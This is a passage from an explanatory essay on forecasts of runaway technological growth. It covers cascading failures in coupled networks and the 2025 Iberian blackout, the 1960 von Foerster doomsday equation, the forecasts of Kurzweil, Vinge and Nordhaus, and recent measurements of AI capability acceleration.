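| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that the pair needs at least 2.4554/k of nodes to survive, where k is the number of links per node. With four links per node, that is 61.4%, so the pair collapses after losing about 39%. Their 2009 preprint of the same title gives a threshold of 1/k for a single network, so a single network with four links per node falls apart only after losing 75%.

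The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair drops from 31% to zero at its threshold because a small cluster can't sustain itself in both networks at once. If only 1% of the nodes still worked, a node would have about a 4% chance of a link to the main cluster in one network, but only a 0.16% chance in both. After a loss of 30%, the pair performs only a little worse than the single network, so an operator might not realise how close it is to collapse.

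Neither threshold depends on the number of nodes, so the model doesn't imply that growth alone makes networks more fragile. With ten links per node, the pair would survive until it had lost about 75% of its nodes. Resilience also depends on how the links are distributed. A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well, but in a coupled pair a hub may depend on a partner with only one link.

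### When connection makes a system sturdier

The model assumes that a node always fails when its partner does. But a computer with a battery can keep running when its power supply fails, and a tank controller that loses contact with its supervisor can keep using the last set point it received.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested the assumption in a simulation of the Polish power grid. They disabled 5% of its 2,383 nodes at random. When a power line failed, its load moved to other lines and could overload them, but a control centre could use the communications network to cut supply or demand in time. Connecting more communications nodes to the grid always made it more robust, whether those nodes had reliable batteries or could be disabled by a local loss of power. Connecting them did harm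 only in a third version, where a communications failure immediately shut down the power node, and Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic.

The simulated control centre always chose the best response, which real operators can't be sure of doing. But the comparison shows that the effect of a connection depends on what happens when it fails, which engineers can often change.

Links can also help by spreading load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated two networks in which an overloaded node passes its load to its neighbours. When the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by 70%. With many more links, the risk rose again because each network could pass more load to the other. The extra links also made larger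 failures possible in the combined system.

Partial coupling is a less certain remedy. *Interdependent networks* (2010) reports that weakening the coupling between two random networks can make their collapse gradual instead of abrupt. But *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) finds that any coupling between two regular lattices makes the collapse abrupt. Geography constrains where power lines run, so real grids may be closer to the lattices.

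### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a cascading failure cut off electricity to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E on the official investigation, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. The sequence below combines the briefing with the more detailed account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

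| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which damps the oscillations but raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and absorb less reactive power. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with 355 megawatts of generation. |
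| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts begin to disconnect in several regions. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects. |

In the Iberian blackout, 27 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the last. Relays, which are automatic switches, disconnect a plant when the voltage is high enough to damage it. But the plants near Granada had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage elsewhere and tripped more relays. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describes two opposing loops. In one, voltage control corrects a deviation. In the other, each disconnection causes more, which is self-reinforcing feedback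 that multiplied failures rather than machines.

Some of the automatic controls made matters worse. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output instead of adjusting it to the voltage. Some relays were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Automatic load shedding cuts off customers when generation falls short, to stop the frequency from falling. It worked as designed, but the think tank Agora Energiewende points out that it raised the voltage even further.

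Other equipment needed more automation. Operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends automating the reactor connections and having generators respond to voltage. The blackout is therefore stronger evidence against badly coordinated control loops than against control loops in general.

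The cascade also differed from the one in Buldyrev and colleagues' model because it spread within the power grid rather than back and forth between power and communications. But dependence between the two slowed the recovery. Voice systems failed at power plants and local distribution companies, although the national grid operators' systems kept working. Several regions tried and failed to restart on their own, so they had to wait for electricity from neighbouring areas.

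Portugal's grid was back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by about 4:00, some fifteen and a half hours after the collapse. Apart from a small area of France, the rest of Europe was almost unaffected because the lines across the border had disconnected automatically. France and Morocco then reconnected and supplied power to help with the restart.

### Testing the combinations

Suppose a plant has ten controllers, each with four operating modes. Together they have 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations of modes. Testing one combination a minute would take about two years, and adding an eleventh controller would increase that to eight. If the controllers couldn't affect one another, forty tests would be enough, one for each mode of each controller. Deliberately separating controllers therefore makes a system easier to test as well as harder to bring down.

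Most combinations are harmless, and engineers concentrate on the ones they expect to cause trouble, but it is hard to know which those are. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the high-voltage network there was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the usual European limit of 420. Relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which can be too high even when the main network's voltage looks normal.

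Albustami and Taha explain that a conventional dynamic check needs a separate simulation for every event, relay setting and state of the grid. They developed a faster method and tested it on simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout. The method flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' response time, and it never classified a plant as safe if the plant disconnected within that time. The result is promising, and more computing power should help further. But the method needs data about each plant's relays, and where the data are missing it can only identify the gap. On the day of the blackout, grid operators could neither monitor nor control most rooftop solar panels.

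González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures following 2025 nationwide*, reports the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the process for restoring Spain's electricity supply. A full test would be hard to do because it would presumably mean blacking out the country on purpose. The European panel recommends the more modest step of testing, at least every three years, whether power stations can start without outside electricity.

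### Approval and security

Regulators often require evidence that a new system is safe before a company may use it, and a substantial change to the system can require new evidence. For example, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, until November 2020, after two crashes in which flight-control software had responded to a faulty sensor.

Like slow adoption, approval slows growth most when every round has to wait for it. The earlier network of factories, expanding by 50% every six months, grew by 125% a year. If each round also needed six months of approval, yearly growth would fall to 50%. But if regulators approved one factory design and its owners then copied it, only the first factory would have to wait. Approval is therefore a bigger obstacle to growth with shrinking doubling times, which repeatedly needs new designs, than to exponential growth with a fixed design,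 as in Binder's forecast. Regulators might also require less evidence for a factory with no people in it than for a car on a public road.

Slow approval can also leave a dangerous system in place. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Spain's grid operator had already noticed that renewable plants weren't helping to control voltage. It was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements when the blackout happened.

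Companies that could be sued over a blackout have good reason of their own to test a new connection before relying on it. The European panel did not assign liability for the 2025 blackout, and Euronews' *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout* (2026) reports that the dispute has since gone to court.

Connected systems can also fail because someone attacks them. Buldyrev and colleagues remove nodes at random, but an attacker can choose the most important ones, and a flaw in one widely used controller could affect every plant that has it. Coupling helped in Korkali and colleagues' simulations, but they acknowledge that automation may let an attack reach more critical components. Such an attack might be hard to spot, judging by Trevino's crowded maps of devices. An attack can also stop machines it never reaches. In May 2021, criminals broke into the business computers of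 Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the company shut its pipeline for five days as a precaution.

Interruptions like these would barely affect the long-run growth of a network that doubled every year, because sixteen hours is only about 0.2% of a year. Lasting damage would matter more. If failures destroyed a tenth of the machines each year, the doubling time would lengthen from 12 months to about 14, and if they destroyed half, growth would stop. The Iberian blackout mostly switched equipment off without destroying it.

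Growth would level off if the share of the network destroyed kept rising as the network expanded. Brummitt and colleagues found that more links can make larger failures possible, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously, but their result comes from a simple model. Real grids show little sign of it so far. UKERC reports an average of one or two major power system outages a year worldwide and thinks grid operators mostly succeed in keeping supplies secure. Fragility is therefore a better reason to expect delays than to rule out runaway growth.

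Prevention requires batteries, spare parts and backup plants, which continually use output that could have gone into expansion. If they took a fifth of what a network would otherwise reinvest, a one-year doubling time would become 15 months. Dividing the network into sections that can run alone may also lose some of the benefit of connecting them. The sections could still share improved designs, though, because engineers can test a design before using it without permanently linking one factory's controllers to another's.

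## Checking the trends and dates behind a forecast

Delays from testing, repairs or scarce parts are hard to predict, yet many forecasters give a year for the singularity, usually by fitting a curve to past growth and extending it into the future. A famous forecast of this kind appeared in *Science* in 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a month before it TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the population at about 8.3 billion.

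### How a curve becomes a date

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, covering the years 0 to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The expression in brackets is the time left until mid-November 2026, when N becomes infinite. The doubling time is always about half the time left, so it was 34 years in 1960 and should have been 10 years by 2007. This pattern corresponds to an exponent p of about 2 in the growth equation dx/dt = a·x^p.

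In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, which slows growth. But people can communicate and cooperate, so von Foerster and colleagues chose this type of formula because they supposed that a larger human population would get better at keeping its members alive. Heylighen's model of population and technology relies on a similar feedback.

A reader can approximate the forecast date with a pocket calculator. The formula's exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that 1/N, where N is world population, falls in nearly a straight line, and N becomes infinite when that line reaches zero. The world had about 1.65 billion people in 1900 and 3.0 billion in 1960, so 1/N, with N in billions, fell from 0.606 to 0.333, a drop of 0.273 in 60 years. At that pace, the remaining 0.333 would take another 73 years to disappear, which gives a date of 2033.

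The exact day was a joke. The fit had a margin of five and a half years either way, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to population growth, according to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), and did not expect the population to become infinite.

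The formula fit the population data closely, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues also worked out how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These margins assume that the population would keep following the same formula, so their shrinking doesn't by itself show growing knowledge of the future.

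### When the population left the curve

The table compares the formula with the actual population.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years the population was ahead of the formula. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that it began to fall behind around 1993. The two accounts nearly agree, since the formula gives 5.6 billion for 1994 and the true figure was about 5.7 billion.

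The problem was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula required growth to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.5% in 1987. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen below 2% by 1987. The total was still ahead of schedule that year only because of the lead it had built up earlier.

Recalculating the date with newer data would also have exposed the problem. The next table repeats the pocket-calculator method with later pairs of years.

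| Population figures used | Year in which the population becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1900 and 1960 | 2033 |
| 1960 and 1980 | 2023 |
| 1980 and 2000 | 2049 |
| 2000 and 2020 | 2098 |

Between 2000 and 2020, the date moved back by 49 years. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the formula, notes that a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17 instead of 0.99. The original forecast fails even if the date is moved to 2032, the latest its margin of error allowed, because the formula still gives almost 15 billion people for 2020.

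People chose to have fewer children. MacEachern reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that cutting the birth rate by about half would hold the population steady. They imagined a control loop, the "peoplo-stat", that would keep the population at a chosen level. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks this was its real subject (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, 2026). Families made much of the change themselves, without a central controller.

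A forecast about machines can fail in the same way. Its exponent reflects how owners have been spending their money, and owners can change their minds, as many did about buying the connected devices that were forecast to number 50 billion by 2020.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress keeps speeding up because each generation of a technology provides tools for making the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. Kurzweil estimated that the pace of progress doubles about every ten years. At that rate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000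 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from his projection of the price of computing. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on such computers, it would add a billion times that capacity every year. He took growth on that scale as the mark of the singularity.

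But the year depends on the threshold he chose, because his curve is finite at every date, even though he thinks computing power grows somewhat faster than exponentially. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, a threshold of a million times human capacity would put the singularity at about 2035. Kurzweil also projects computing power, and he has to assume that software will turn it into intelligence. His 2029 date is easier to check because it refers to an ability that people can test, and it looks much less rash now than it did in 2005.

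### Objections to the curve

Nordmann calls forecasts like this simple-minded extrapolation. One of his examples is the brain-machine interface, a device that lets people control a computer with their thoughts. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute through one, and in 2006 they could send 40. The forecast was that communication from the brain would be as fast as speech by 2020 if that progress continued.

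Almost any curve can be fitted to two measurements. A straight line through these two puts brain interfaces at about 170 bits a minute in 2020, and an exponential puts them at about 1.4 million. Speech carries a few thousand bits a minute, so linear growth would leave brain interfaces far slower than speech in 2020, while exponential growth would have taken them past it years earlier.

Nordmann also had a practical reason for doubt, because sending each bit took great concentration. Willett and colleagues reported in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) that implanted electrodes let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. The forecast was too early, but the technology got further than Nordmann seems to have expected.

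His point about Moore's law is stronger. Chip makers adopted the law as a plan and spent enormous sums to keep up with it, so the steady trend is partly a result of their effort. That makes it poor evidence about industries without such a plan.

The physicist Theodore Modis disputes another part of the evidence. Kurzweil plotted lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, many of them assembled by Modis, and showed that the milestones come closer together towards the present. But people choose what counts as a milestone, and they know recent history in more detail. A list might include both the personal computer and the Internet but have only one entry for hundreds of thousands of years of improvements to stone tools. The milestones would then cluster near the present even if the pace of change had been constant.

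In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen such lists. An S-curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off below a ceiling. Modis preferred the S-curve, partly because it fitted well and partly on grounds of common sense, and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum. But his conclusion depends on the same kind of milestones as Kurzweil's. Modis also inferred from the curve that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, though a list of turning points is weak evidence for such a claim.

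Early on, an S-curve looks almost exponential, as in the earlier example of growth towards a ceiling. In the simplest case, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A rate that starts at 14% a year is still 12.6% at a tenth of the ceiling, and noise in the data could easily hide that difference. The rate doesn't fall to 7% until halfway to the ceiling.

The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. Take two S-curves that both start at 1 and at first grow by 14% a year, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. They reach 63 and 66 after thirty years, and about 820 and 3,080 after sixty. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limit of this kind to von Foerster's formula and gets a reasonable fit to the population data, but those data include the decades in which growth slowed. So a critic who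 says that all growth eventually levels off is probably right about anything physical, but still can't say when that will happen.

### Whether one curve replaces another

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one levels off, another takes over. Computing has gone through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and its price kept falling. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, for instance, they switched to transistors.

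This answers the objection for computing so far, but it depends on successors arriving in time. Suppose each technology improves performance a hundredfold over twenty years and then stops. If every successor is ready when it is needed, performance doubles about every three years. If each one comes ten years late, the average doubling time is four and a half years, and if one never comes, progress ends. This happened to the speed of passenger aircraft. Jets replaced propellers, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Computing has a good record, with five technologies in a row, but that is weak evidence about motors, concrete or gear reducers.

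### Vinge's window is still open

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2010 he repeated both dates and called the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring catastrophe. He noted that computer hardware was still on the path that the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected for machines as capable as people, but he did not derive the window from a single fitted curve.

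Despite its successes in mathematics, AI does not yet meet Vinge's standard of surpassing people in every intellectual and creative respect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one test, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

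Four years remain in Vinge's window, and at the recent pace of progress much could change. It is too early to judge whether his dates were right. If superhuman AI arrived in 2029, they would be right even if Digital Gaia did not yet exist.

### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

The economist William Nordhaus asked what else should be happening if explosive growth were approaching, rather than fitting a curve and reading off a date. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) considers two ways cheap computing could cause such growth.

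One possible path to a singularity depends on what people buy. Suppose computing and other information products improve by 10% a year and everything else by 1%. If people spend a tenth of their money on information products, average improvement is about 1.9% a year. If they spend nine-tenths, it is 9.1%. As information products get cheaper, growth speeds up only if people spend a growing share of their income on them. If people mostly spend the savings on other things, such as housing or haircuts, the information sector shrinks as a share of the economy. Nordhaus found no sign of the shift in spending that this path requires.

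The other way works through production. If computers and machines can easily replace workers, companies will keep adding computers and machines as they get cheaper. Owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings and software, should then receive a growing share of income, and productivity should rise faster and faster. Capital per dollar of output should rise too, and information technology should make up more of that capital.

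Most of these signs were missing. Productivity growth, for example, had not accelerated. Capital's share of income and the importance of information technology within capital had risen, but so slowly that explosive growth would be about a century away if the trends continued. At a steady pace, a share that rose from 35% to 40% in twenty years would take another 160 years to reach 80%.

The tests are a useful check on forecasts because they cover the whole economy, so a breakthrough in one laboratory would not satisfy them. Their weakness is that they rely on past data. Nordhaus's data predate the spread of language models, and companies can take years to change how they work. Jones and Tonetti report a fall in computers' share of American business income, which serves as a similar, more recent test and is also evidence against an early singularity. But if AI began replacing office workers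 quickly, capital's share might rise more in a few years than it had in the previous forty.

### The acceleration in AI training

The sharpest recent acceleration is in AI. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the company's own computer code.

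Writing for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss is a logarithm, so the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

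The second line covers only about nine months. On those estimates, the loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 from then until November. A steady fall to the same level over the whole four years would have been about 0.047 a year, a little over twice the rate before February 2026.

That arithmetic matters because the improvement may have been delayed progress rather than a sudden speedup. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, then described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is the whole explanation, the fast decline should end once the backlog runs out. If AI is now speeding up its own development, the decline should continue through 2027 or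 get steeper. Nine months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The measurement may also have problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ord, who studied the mathematics of intelligence explosions, suspects the bend is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The blog's author doubts Ord's explanation.

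Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as working code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point and publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

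AI progress from 2023 to 2026 somewhat supports Kurzweil's reply about successive technologies. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but reinforcement learning made the models much better, and then pretraining began to improve again.

### One speed-up or many

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI capability, ECI and MCI, show no break in 2026 that matches the sevenfold change. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

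Those measures do show earlier and smaller accelerations. METR also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models, which raises growth from about threefold to about tenfold a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about the human times. This changed the doubling time by at most 10%, although the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of runaway growth depends on the doubling time, so this result is reassuring about the trend.

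Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of its four metrics around the time reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in text before answering. Progress did not speed up on the fourth metric, which is based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools.

Runaway growth would require more than one acceleration. The doubling time would have to fall again, to less than two months, and then keep falling. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at the two leading companies separately. OpenAI's progress on the ECI index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. If these were two successive accelerations at the frontier, AI would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. It appears to be improving about twice as fast, which suggests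 that Anthropic made the same change as OpenAI, but later.

METR's own estimate for Anthropic is similar, a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, but METR interprets it differently. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI itself probably caused much of the gain, though it has no decisive evidence. If METR is right, the feedback loop in AI research has started. Another halving of the doubling time at both companies would be much better evidence of runaway growth than another year at the present rate.

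### Which path the evidence supports

Physical trends are much slower. The number of connected devices takes more than five years to double, and the world's production of robotic arms takes about eight. American factories that adopted AI became less productive at first. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) reported that world energy use was rising by about 2% a year, which means doubling every 35 years. That figure is old, but energy use would have to grow many times faster to come close to the growth in METR's task lengths.

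Energy is worth watching because a runaway expansion of factories could hardly avoid using more of it. Chaisson calculates that after about eight more doublings the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 3 °C, even without greenhouse gases. At 2% a year, that would take some 280 years. If energy use doubled every year along with output, as it might in Binder's industrial explosion, it would take eight. (Solar panels on the ground would largely avoid the problem, since they use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.)

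The evidence of acceleration therefore bears almost entirely on AI models, the first path on Vinge's list. OpenAI measured loss on stored computer code, and most of the gains came from better training in data centres. Neither the loss curve nor the task lengths depend on connected devices such as thermostats and water meters. The relevant trend for Digital Gaia would be in what networks of sensors and actuators can do together, which none of these measurements covers.

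The AI trend could still matter for machines indirectly, by supplying the capable controllers that forecasts of self-reproducing factories assume. Such progress should eventually appear in physical measurements, such as fewer hours of human repair work per machine, or a doubling time for robotic arms that falls from eight years to four and then to two. METR's doubling time of a few months for AI tasks cannot replace those measurements, because a model can improve a great deal before another factory is built.
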